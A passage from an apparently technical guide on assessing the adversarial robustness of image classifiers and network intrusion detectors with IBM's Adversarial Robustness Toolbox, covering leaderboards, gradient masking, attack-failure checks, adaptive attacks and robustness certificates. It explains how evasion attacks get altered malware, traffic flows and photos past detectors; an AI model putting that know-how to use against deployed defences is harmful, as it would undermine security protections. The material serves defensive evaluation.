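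The choice of test inputs also affects measured robustness. Petrov and Hospedales used only images that all five of their models classified correctly with at least 98% confidence, so that random attacks would be less effective. In a robustness report, the same selection would make a model look more robust than it is, because it removes the inputs nearest the decision boundary.

A detector that resists altered versions of known attacks may still miss new ones. Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and then tested it on that family. The convolutional network had caught at least 90.9% of altered known attacks at budgets up to 0.2, but it caught an average of 25.8% of flows from the families left out of its training.

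### RobustBench for scale

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to score image classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. Its best-known category uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and *VanillaBench* counts 98 models in it. A network with no defence typically classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but close to 0% after AutoAttack at this budget.

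*Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, lists entries from a March 2026 leaderboard snapshot. One model has 88.74% clean accuracy and 66.10% robust accuracy. Another has 93.69% and 63.89%, which makes it better on ordinary photos but worse under attack. Neither model tops the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Even a strong defence fails on roughly a third of these photos after changes that most people would not notice.

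Small gaps on the leaderboard deserve little weight in an assessment. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and got scores about half a point above the official ones. Leaving out an attack can only raise a score, while using a smaller sample can raise or lower it. The marketplace's 46% is only loosely comparable with these figures because its photos and categories are different.

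### Inputs that have to stay valid

FGSM, PGD and the other attacks above limit only the size of a change, which is not enough to keep a table row or a traffic record valid. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) distinguishes domain constraints, which every valid record must meet, from class-specific constraints, which a record must meet to belong to its class. A network flow with two destination ports breaks a domain constraint. A flow that ends its connection immediately is valid, but it breaks a class-specific constraint for Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open.

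Vitorino and colleagues ran ART's Jacobian Saliency Map Attack, which changes only the few most influential features, on a randomly chosen Slowloris flow. The altered flow evaded detection, but it was addressed to ports 80 and 88 at once and carried a flag that closes the connection. The perturbation was small in terms of the number of features changed, but no attacker could have sent the resulting flow. The researchers examined only one flow in each of two datasets, so this is evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

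Zaro measured how often attacks break the rules that link features, though not with ART. Some features in the dataset are calculated from others, such as bytes per second, which must equal total bytes divided by duration. If an attack changes 1,000 bytes over 2 seconds to 1,050 bytes over 1.9 seconds, the rate has to become 553, but an attack that treats the rate as a separate feature might set it to 480. Averaged over eight such rules, between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke a rule. The figure was already 74% to 81% at ε = 0.05, so small budgets didn't help much.

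Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The convolutional network's detection rate under SimBA at ε = 0.5 rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, and the other detectors' rates changed even less, so the attacks did not depend on breaking the rules here. This may not hold for other data, and a flow that passes all eight rules could still be one that no real sequence of packets would produce.

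Vitorino and colleagues designed their own attack to keep flows realistic, and they describe the Slowloris example it produced as valid traffic, but the altered flow's reported values are inconsistent. The original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes 9 packets, and its average gap of 13.6 seconds between packets gives the same count. The altered flow lasted 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which makes 5.1 packets, but its average gap of 19.4 seconds implies about 7.1. An assessor can run checks like this on every adversarial example with a few lines of code before counting it as a success.

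ART can enforce some constraints during the attack. FGSM and PGD accept a `mask` that locks features the attacker can't change, such as the server's replies. The assessor has to round whole-number features and recalculate dependent ones separately, then query the model again, because these corrections may undo the misclassification. ART's LowProFool, an attack for tabular data, favours changes to features that people are less likely to check. This makes the changes less noticeable but doesn't make the record valid.

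The constraints on malware are stricter still, because the altered file has to run and do its damage. Changing one byte of an instruction can crash a program, while adding 10,000 bytes that it never reads leaves it working, even though the addition is 10,000 times as large in l0. ART's Malware Gradient Descent attack therefore changes only parts of the file that don't affect what the program does. The sensible final test is to run the altered file on an isolated machine and see whether it still works.

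### An ART study of intrusion detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used ART to test 15 models that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. The dataset had 6.3 million flow records, 18% of them malicious, and a fifth of the records were held back for testing. Alatawi trained one of the 15 models, a neural network, as a surrogate and ran eight ART attacks on it, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner, and HopSkipJump. Alatawi then tested all 15 models on the altered malicious records. For the other 14 models, the threat model is an attacker who never queries the target.

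The average share of malicious records that the models caught fell from 87% to 67%. The 67% covers unaltered and altered records together, so it is not a robust accuracy. The test set had 230,879 unaltered malicious records and 205,224 altered ones. If the models still caught 87% of the unaltered records, an overall 67% means they caught only about 45% of the altered ones. The paper gives the average success rate of the attacks on undefended models as 0.41 in one place and 0.56 in another. The 45% estimate fits 0.56, since it implies that the models missed about 55% of the altered records. Even 0.56 overstates the effect of the attacks, because the models already missed 13% of malicious records without any alteration.

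It is doubtful that an attacker could produce these records. Alatawi rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and generated the attacks on the rescaled values. He describes the result as an analysis of features rather than of attacks that could be sent as packets. Flow records of this type include a protocol number, which is 6 for TCP. If that column runs from 0 to 255, an increase of 0.01 in the rescaled feature turns 6 into 8.55, which is not a valid protocol number. The paper also doesn't report epsilon, so readers can't judge how much the attacks changed the records.

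Another of Alatawi's results strengthens the doubt. A classifier trained to tell which attack had altered a record identified FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO almost perfectly. Attacks this easy to identify may be producing values that never occur in real traffic. If so, a simple validity check could reject the records before they reach a model. The study's best defence, which cut the attacks' success rate to 0.03, was trained on examples from the same eight attacks and may have learned to spot the traces they leave.

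Robust accuracy can depend as much on what the attacker may change as on whether the adversarial examples are valid. Vitorino and colleagues attacked a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Its accuracy on malicious flows fell from over 99% to a very low figure after 50 rounds. Zaro attacked a random forest on a corrected version of the same dataset, and it still detected at least 99% of malicious flows at ε = 0.5. Vitorino and colleagues let the attack alter every numerical feature by 10% to 30% of its range in each round. Zaro fixed everything outside the attacker's control, including the server's replies, and capped the total change. The models and data also differed, which may have contributed to the gap. A client who read only "random forest, CIC-IDS2017, evasion attack" couldn't tell why the results were so different.

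## When an attack fails and the model is not robust

If an attack changes a photo within the budget and the model misclassifies it, that proves an adversarial example exists. When an attack fails, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the search missed one. Robust accuracy counts the photo as robust in both cases, so a failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was working properly.

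Gradient masking can make attacks fail without making a model much harder to fool. The model still has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attack find them. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner's attack broke, is a clear example. It trains a network to give extremely confident answers. Suppose the logit for the correct class is 200 and all the others are 0. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds to zero. The correct class has a probability of exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and does not change the photo it started from.

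Wrapping the network so that it returns logits doesn't prevent vanishing gradients, because the usual training loss converts the logits to probabilities. The attack has to use a loss computed directly from the logits, whose gradients don't vanish. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a distilled classifier of handwritten digits with PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 95%. When they used a loss on the logits instead, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

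### A mistake that researchers kept making

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in 2018 under the name "obfuscated gradients", and showed that published defences were much weaker than claimed. Guidelines for testing defences followed in 2019, but Pintor and colleagues report that they had little effect because they are hard to apply. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to re-test 13 defences that had appeared since the guidelines, and found that the original evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all 13.

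Running many attacks does not show that a model is robust if the attacks are faulty. Ling and colleagues used their testing platform, DeepSec (2019), to run 16 attacks against 13 models. In a critique published the same year, Carlini found implementation errors and badly configured attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues also object in *AttackBench* (2024) that DeepSec tested only one arbitrary perturbation budget.

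Pintor and colleagues identified six ways a gradient attack can fail and wrote a test to detect each one automatically.

### Checking the gradients before the attack

Two of the tests check the model's gradients and need only ten randomly chosen inputs. An assessor should run them first, because bad gradients can spoil the attack on every input.

A gradient is unusable if it is zero everywhere or if the program can't compute it. The cause may be a rounding step, or saturated probabilities as in defensive distillation. The test is to compute the gradient for each of the ten inputs and check for zeros and errors. In ART, the estimator's `loss_gradient` method computes the gradient. The remedy is to approximate the step that causes the problem with BPDA, or to use a loss that avoids it.

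A gradient can also exist but point in a useless direction. This happens with randomised defences and with some deterministic ones. A k-winners-take-all network, for example, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at one point shows little about the loss a short distance away.

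To detect this, Pintor and colleagues make 100 random changes to an input, each with an l2 norm of at most 0.001, and measure the average change in the loss relative to its original value. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at the original input and 0.30, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.60 at four nearby points. The relative changes are 40%, 60%, 10% and 20%, which average 32.5%. The test flags any average of 10% or more. A model trained on adversarial examples scored 0.06%, the k-winners-take-all network scored 41%, and a defence that randomly transforms each image scored the maximum of 100%.

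The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages over many random versions of the input so that the jumps cancel out and the overall slope remains. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 nearby points for the k-winners-take-all network, so each step of the attack took roughly 2,000 times as much computation.

### Checking the search afterwards

The other four failures concern the search itself.

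An attack can succeed and still be recorded as a failure if it returns its last point instead of its best. Suppose a 40-step attack makes the network misclassify a photo from step 17 to step 23, but a later step moves the photo back across the decision boundary, and the network classifies it correctly at step 40. If the attack returns only the photo from step 40, the assessor won't see that it succeeded. Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success. They detect it by checking the attack's whole path for adversarial examples, and fix it by saving the best one. In the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all network, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

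**Taking too few steps.** If an attack is still making progress when it stops, its failure doesn't show that the model is robust. The test records the best loss so far at each step and measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. For example, if an attack that minimizes a loss lowers it from 2.0 to 0.62 by step 30 and to 0.50 by step 40, where it stops, the last ten steps account for 0.12 of the 1.5 improvement, or 8%. A share of 1% or more means the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

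The original test of one defence, an ensemble of networks, used an attack with only ten steps of 0.003 and a perturbation budget of 0.031. Ten steps could move a pixel by at most 0.030, so the attack could not use its full budget. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

**Ignoring part of the defence.** An attack may target a simplified copy of the system that lacks the real one's compression step or detector. The assessor is then running a transfer attack, often without realising it. In ART, this happens when the user leaves a defence out of the estimator. The assessor can check for the problem by looking for altered inputs that fool the copy but not the real system. The remedy is to attack the whole system, including any detector.

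In one case the defence compressed each image as a JPEG, but the original evaluation attacked the network without the compression. That evaluation used DeepFool, which stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so its adversarial examples are easily undone. Pintor and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that also had an output layer designed to mislead attackers. They used BPDA to approximate the compression and the output layer, and PGD to push each image well past the boundary. Robust accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

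An attack can get stuck in a flat region or a dip in the loss. The test for this is to run the attack without a perturbation budget. It can then turn a photo into any other photo, including one of another class, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with it. The usual remedy is a different loss, but choosing one takes judgement, and Pintor and colleagues don't claim to have automated that choice.

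An attack can fail because its version of PGD multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of by the gradient's sign. Two of the original evaluations had this problem, which is simple to fix. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.001, a pixel moves by 0.00001 per step, so 50 steps move it by 0.0005, while the perturbation budget is 0.031.

### What the repairs did to published results

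Pintor and colleagues repeated seven evaluations on 100 images each. This table compares robust accuracy in each original evaluation with robust accuracy after the repairs. The middle columns give results for APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, with each of its two losses.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD, ordinary loss | APGD, logit ratio | Repaired |
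|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients, last point returned | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, last point returned | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Steps far too small | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
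| JPEG compression | Compression left out | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (a detector) | Steps too small, search stuck | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Testing only 100 images leaves a wide margin of error, but most of these drops far exceed it. Six of the defences were already known to have flawed evaluations, so the table mostly shows that the tests would have caught known mistakes. The exception is Deep Neural Rejection, whose evaluation nobody had faulted before. Four of its designers, including Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, were among the researchers who broke it here.

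The middle columns show that automated attacks can overestimate robustness. Defensive distillation looked almost perfectly robust against APGD with one loss, but its measured robustness fell to zero with the other. The ordinary loss worked better against the two detectors. Running both versions and keeping the stronger attack's result would have been enough for four of the seven defences. Even the stronger version left k-winners-take-all at 28%, compared with 9% after the repairs, and JPEG compression at 51%, compared with 1%.

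The tests don't flag every evaluation. Pintor and colleagues also ran PGD on an adversarially trained model and measured a robust accuracy of 48%, which triggered none of the six warnings. They then ran APGD on six more recent defences, most of them from RobustBench, and the unlimited attack failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried per defence. They call these evaluations unreliable but do not report a better attack that lowers any of the figures.

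At least some of those failures may come from how the attack handled a very large budget. APGD failed on all ten images for the model by Stutz and colleagues, one of the six. Cinà and colleagues later ran APGD on a model trained by the same method, but started with a small budget and doubled it after each failure. The original code succeeded on an average of 100% of images across that model and four others. Raising the budget in stages therefore seems wise before concluding that an attack is stuck.

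The same faults affect attacks on other data. In a test of MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, an attack altered files without breaking them, and MalConv still detected 26% of the altered files. For 12% of all the files, the attack had found a version that evaded detection but then discarded it. Saving those versions should lower the detection rate to about 14%.

Passing all six tests does not establish that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which check for known kinds of bug and can't show that a program has none.

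### Whether ART still returns the last point

Pintor and colleagues found the last-point fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: ART 1.11.0, CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In ART, the fault affected the NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow implementations.

It is unclear whether ART has since fixed it. The notes by IBM Research for version 1.17.0 do not mention PGD, and the notes for 1.20.0 on NewReleases list nothing under "Changed" or "Fixed". But a fix could have come in another release, or without a note, so an assessor should test the installed version. This sketch does so on a few dozen photos that the marketplace's network classifies correctly:

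```python
ever_fooled = np.zeros(len(x_small), dtype=bool)

for steps in range(1, 41):
    attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
        white_box, norm=np.inf, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
        max_iter=steps, num_random_init=0, verbose=False,
    )
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_small, y=y_small)
    fooled = white_box.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) != y_small
    ever_fooled |= fooled

print("fooled after 40 steps:", fooled.sum())
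print("fooled at any step:", ever_fooled.sum())
```

Without a random start, a 17-step attack follows the same path as the first 17 steps of a 40-step attack, so the loop checks every point on that 40-step path. If the second number is larger than the first, the 40-step attack discarded successes. If they are equal, the fault did no harm on these photos, though it may still be there. The loop takes 820 steps per photo instead of 40, so it uses a small sample. It assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same input.

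*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for another security-testing library, SecML-Torch, shows how much the fault can matter. It attacks a k-winners-take-all network with Foolbox's PGD and reports a robust accuracy of 100%. With the same settings, SecML-Torch's own PGD, which keeps the best point, lowers this to 60%, and an adaptive attack lowers it to 20%. The tutorial uses only five images, so each drop is two images, but the results fall in the same order as in the larger experiment by Pintor and colleagues.

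AutoAttack can cause a related problem because it returns the original input when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when the assessor attacks the target directly. But an assessor who attacks a surrogate and then uploads the results to the target would test it on some unaltered photos and count them as failed attacks.

### AttackBench and the default settings

Two libraries' implementations of the same attack can give different results. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original researchers' code. They tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photos. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting each prediction and each gradient calculation as one pass, and mostly kept each implementation's default settings.

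They scored the attacks by what they call optimality. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks had found and treated it as the best possible. They then plotted robust accuracy against the budget, once for the attack under test and once for this imaginary best attack. A strong attack makes the curve drop quickly, which leaves a small area under it. The score is

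optimality = (B − A) / (B − A_best)

where A is the area under the attack's curve and A_best is the area for the best attack. B is the area for an attack that never succeeds, which is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image.

Suppose a model classifies four photos correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. B is then 4, and A_best is 2.5, because the area under a curve like this equals the average perturbation. If an attack needs twice as much for every photo, its perturbations are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Those above 4 count as 4, so A is 3.5 and the score is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The attack fooled the model on all four photos, but with perturbations twice as large as the smallest known, so the score isn't the share of photos on which it succeeded.

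On CIFAR-10, ART's version of APGD was among the weakest implementations:

| Norm | Original code | ART |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 90.9% | 25.6% |
| l-infinity | 97.5% | 77.5% |

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART runs APGD from five random starting points by default, while the original uses one. APGD searches within a fixed perturbation limit, epsilon, so they had to run it at a series of epsilons to find the smallest that worked. They allowed 2,000 passes per image, enough for ten runs of 200. If each of the five restarts uses 200 passes, a single epsilon can take 1,000, and the attack stops after two epsilons, before it has tried smaller perturbations.

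The gap therefore comes from ART's default settings when the number of passes is fixed, and it does not show that ART's algorithm is wrong. An assessor who tests a single epsilon and has the extra computing time will usually get a stronger attack from five restarts than from one. If computing time is limited, one restart with more steps may be better.

The restarts may not explain the whole l1 gap either. The original code's entry for that norm is a special l1 version of APGD, while ART's is labelled just APGD. *Mind the box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced the special version because PGD had no standard form for l1 and the existing l1 versions were less effective than other attacks. The l-infinity comparison, which shows a gap of 20 points, is probably fairer.

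Other libraries also had weak results, and an attack's original code sometimes did worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, the original version of APGD scored 39.1% under l-infinity, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two used different loss functions. AttackBench saved the best point that each attack found, so its scores don't reflect the last-point fault. An assessor who runs an affected version of PGD outside AttackBench could get worse results than its AttackBench score suggests.

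In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) apply these results to regulation. They mention the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and argue that a robustness certificate may be invalid if it was based on a weak attack. They advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it, which is sensible but a lot of work for a small assessment team. Comparing two libraries on the same photos takes less work and can also show that something is wrong.

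### A checklist for a failed attack

The less demanding checks come first so that the assessor can find a broken attack early. If a check reveals a fault, the assessor should repair the attack and start again from the first check.

1. **Run the attack with an unlimited budget.** For pixels from 0 to 1 under an l-infinity norm, `eps=1` lets the attack turn any photo into any other. Raise epsilon in stages and increase the step size along with it. Robust accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is not working on this model, and its results at 8/255 mean nothing. ART's `SecurityCurve` tool runs PGD at a range of budgets and includes a check for gradient masking.

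2. **Add steps until the result settles.** If robust accuracy is 58% after 40 steps, 51% after 80, 50% after 160 and 50% after 320, then 160 steps are enough. The number of steps multiplied by the step size should be several times the budget, so that the search can reach the edge and still change direction.

3. **Add restarts.** If the twentieth restart is still finding new adversarial examples, success depends on where the search happens to begin, and more restarts would probably lower the figure further.

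4. **Compare a black-box attack with the white-box one.** An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with only query access can, so Square should never succeed where a good white-box attack fails. Compare the results photo by photo. If PGD fools the network on 400 photos and Square on 350, PGD looks stronger, but if 40 of Square's successes are photos on which PGD failed, PGD has missed at least 40.

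5. **Repeat the attack with a second library.** Use the same photos, budget, loss, steps and restarts. If the results differ by more than a few photos, find out why, and use the lower robust accuracy in the meantime.

6. **Design an adaptive attack.** If the system has any defence beyond the model itself, build an attack that takes every part of that defence into account.

RobustBench uses a version of the fourth check. It flags a model if its robust accuracy is lower under Square than under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. A similar check would have raised a flag in Zaro's study of intrusion detectors, where SimBA slightly outperformed white-box PGD. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence, because black-box attacks need many queries and may fail for reasons other than the model's robustness.

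For the fifth check, SecML-Torch may save some work because its PGD class can run Foolbox's version, AdvLib's version or its own through the same interface (*Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page lists the default attacks in ART's AutoAttack as PGD, two versions of APGD, DeepFool and Square. The standard AutoAttack includes FAB and has neither plain PGD nor DeepFool, so a score from ART's version is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores. The default step size in ART's version is 0.1, more than three times a budget of 8/255, so an assessor who lowers `eps` should lower `eps_step` as well.

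### Building the adaptive attack

To design an adaptive attack, an attacker first works out what would have to happen for an altered input to get past every part of the particular system. If the marketplace adds a detector that blocks suspicious photos, for example, a seller then needs the network to misclassify the photo and the detector to let it through.

Let m be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the network is wrong when m is below zero. Let d be the detector's score, so the site blocks the photo when d is above zero. Ordinary PGD attacks only the network. It might bring m down to −6 while d rises to 2, and the site would block the photo. If the same thing happened across a thousand photos, the combined system could look almost perfectly robust.

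An adaptive attack could instead minimise the larger of m and d, and might bring both to −0.5 within the same perturbation budget. The network would be less confidently wrong than before, but the photo would be accepted. Pintor and colleagues found a similar problem with Deep Neural Rejection, which has an extra class for suspicious inputs. PGD sometimes got stuck in that class until they changed the attack to avoid it.

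Some defences work by making the loss unreliable. Against these, the assessor can ignore the model's own gradients and estimate the slope from predictions at many nearby points. SecML-Torch does this for k-winners-take-all, using 300 samples at every step.

Designing an adaptive attack is hard to automate and depends on how well the assessor understands the defence. Assessors who built the defence may struggle to attack it with conviction, so it helps to have someone else do it, with access to the source code and enough time. The report should state who designed the attack, what they knew and how long they spent on it, because someone with a month to work might break a defence that survived an afternoon of testing.

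## Robustness scores and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. ART can also help an assessor estimate the size of the smallest change to an input that would make the model misclassify it. For the three-feature model in the section on evasion attacks, that size is 0.218 in l2. Calculating it exactly for a large neural network usually takes too much computation, so an assessor has to find an upper or lower bound instead.

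A successful attack shows that the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example is at most the size of the change the attack made. A certificate proves that this distance is at least some value, provided the certificate's assumptions hold. Methods such as CLEVER estimate a lower bound without proving it. Any of the three can appear in a report as a "robustness score", so assessors have to specify which one they are quoting.

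### Empirical robustness

ART's empirical robustness summarises an attack that the assessor has run. Nicolae and colleagues define it as

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ ‖x_i′ − x_i‖ / ‖x_i‖

where x_i is an input, x_i′ is the altered version, and I is the set of inputs on which the attack succeeded. It is the average size of a successful change relative to the size of the input, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust model.

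The score can mislead because it leaves out every input on which the attack failed. Suppose an attack fools model A on 90 of 100 photos with an average relative change of 0.10, and fools model B on 5 of 100 with an average of 0.04. These averages are the models' scores, so A looks more robust even though the attack fooled it 18 times as often. If the attack never succeeds, the formula has nothing to average.

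Reporting the success rate next to the score mostly avoids this problem. A better summary is the median change over all 100 photos, counting each failed attack as a larger change than any successful one. The median is a number for model A and "none found" for model B, which correctly ranks model B as more robust.

Because the score divides the length of each change by ‖x_i‖, it also depends on how bright the test photos are. A change of length 1 counts as 0.10 on a photo of length 10 but as 0.05 on a brighter photo of length 20.

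### Loss sensitivity

Loss sensitivity is the average l2 norm of the loss gradient at the test inputs, and it can be computed without running an attack. A low value is meant to indicate a smooth model, whose error changes little when the input changes.

Loss sensitivity is easy to lower without making the model any harder to fool. If a two-class network gives a photo logits of 2 and 0, multiplying all the network's logits by ten changes no labels, so every adversarial example still works. But the network becomes far more confident, and the loss gradient for this photo shrinks by a factor of nearly six million. Defensive distillation has much the same effect. A loss sensitivity close to zero is therefore better treated as a sign of gradient masking than as evidence of robustness.

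### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It starts from the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus a rival's. If the margin is 3 and can't fall by more than 6 for each unit of change in the input, an attacker must change the input by at least 3/6, or 0.5, to bring the margin to zero.

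In the three-feature model the score serves as the margin, and its slopes are 2, −1 and 0.5 everywhere. In l2, the score can fall by at most √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.29 per unit, so dividing the input's score of 0.5 by 2.29 gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, 0.218. In l-infinity, the maximum fall per unit is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, 3.5, and 0.5/3.5 gives 0.143, the perturbation size at which FGSM flipped the class.

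A network's slopes vary, so the calculation needs the steepest slope anywhere within some radius R of the input. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Pick random points within the radius, compute the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest gradient norm in the batch.
2. Repeat for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope.
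4. Divide the margin by that estimate, and report R if the result is larger than R.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. It can extrapolate a little beyond the steepest slope in the sample, but it can't account for a much steeper area that no sample came near. If such an area takes up a millionth of the region, 204,800 random points will miss it about 81% of the time.

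Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network is as easy to fool as before, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the model as constant and rates it extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theory, and the ramps are almost as unlikely to be sampled. Goodfellow's more practical complaint was that numerical rounding can also wipe out gradients and CLEVER gives no warning when it does, so a user can't tell whether a good score comes from the model or the arithmetic.

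Several of CLEVER's designers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and that it samples a whole region, which helps when gradients are masked only in a small patch. They added BPDA to handle rounding steps, arguing that CLEVER is a white-box tool for people who know how their network processes its input. In a test on 100 ImageNet photos with a 121-layer network, the masking steps no longer raised the score. For randomly chosen target classes, the average was 0.356 with no defence, 0.262 when the input had fewer brightness levels, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

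This deals with the staircase if the assessor knows it is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew the cause could work around it, but the reply provides no warning for a user who doesn't. Using logits also doesn't help with units that saturate deeper in the network, and the result is still an estimate rather than a bound.

A higher CLEVER score doesn't show that a defence works. The original paper reported better scores for networks with defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken. Distillation may well have slightly increased the smallest change needed to fool a network, but evidently not enough to stop their attacks.

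ART computes CLEVER for one input at a time, in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm. A score equal to R on nearly every input means that R was too small or that the gradients are masked, so the gradient checks from the previous section should come first. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same inputs provides another check. If the attack succeeds with a change smaller than the score, the score is too high for that input.

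### The GREAT Score

Version 1.20.0 of ART added the GREAT Score, according to NewReleases. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose it as a fast measure of robustness over a whole distribution of images rather than a particular test set. A generative model produces artificial images of known classes, and the classifier runs once on each. The score for one image is

√(π/2) · max(f_c − f_k, 0)

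where f_c is the classifier's output for the correct class and f_k is the highest output for any other class, both between 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.2 give 1.253 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The GREAT Score is the average over all the images.

Li and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that this average is a certified lower bound on the average l2 change needed to fool the classifier. The proof relies on a theorem that the average of a bounded function over Gaussian noise changes only gradually as the noise is shifted. Here the noise is the generator's random input, but an attacker alters the finished image, and the proof treats the two as interchangeable. It also applies the same shift to every image, whereas an attacker chooses a different change for each.

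A one-pixel example shows that the claim can be false. Suppose a generator produces dark images with brightness 0.49 and light ones with brightness 0.51, and a classifier separates them at 0.5 with complete confidence. The GREAT Score is 1.25, which is more than the brightness range, yet changing the brightness by just over 0.01 makes the classifier mislabel any of these images.

The score measures confidence, which depends on how the last layer scales its outputs. Li and colleagues calibrate the score by adjusting that scaling until the ranking of models agrees as closely as possible with the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the calibrated score depends on that attack. For one of their models, calibration raised the score from 0.112 to 0.909 without moving the decision boundary.

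Their experiments do show that the score can rank models usefully. On 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect agreement. But with an ordinary softmax output, the best correlation they could achieve was −0.50, closer to the reverse order. All 17 scores were below the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, as a lower bound should be. An undefended but confident network would have been a harder test, because those averages all exceeded 1.08 and the score can never exceed 1.25.

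The result also depends on the generator, because if its images are unrealistic or belong to the wrong class, the average is over the wrong distribution. Sampling error is a smaller problem. For the 500 images Li and colleagues used, their formula guarantees only ±0.80 at 95% confidence, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives about ±0.08.

The GREAT Score's main advantage is speed. For one large network it took 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack, and it needs only confidence scores. Li and colleagues used it to compare six online services that guess a person's gender from a face, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. The score is a reasonable way to decide where to attack first, but an assessor shouldn't report it as a guarantee.

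### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does come with a valid proof, but the proof covers a modified version of the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, and return the class that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose it chooses the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. No l2 change smaller than

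R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof covers the worst possible classifier that still chooses the right class for 90% of noisy copies. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the input, perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of 0.3 equals 0.6 standard deviations and lowers the 90% to about 75%. A change of 0.64 reaches the boundary and lowers it to 50%, which ties the vote. No larger l2 radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

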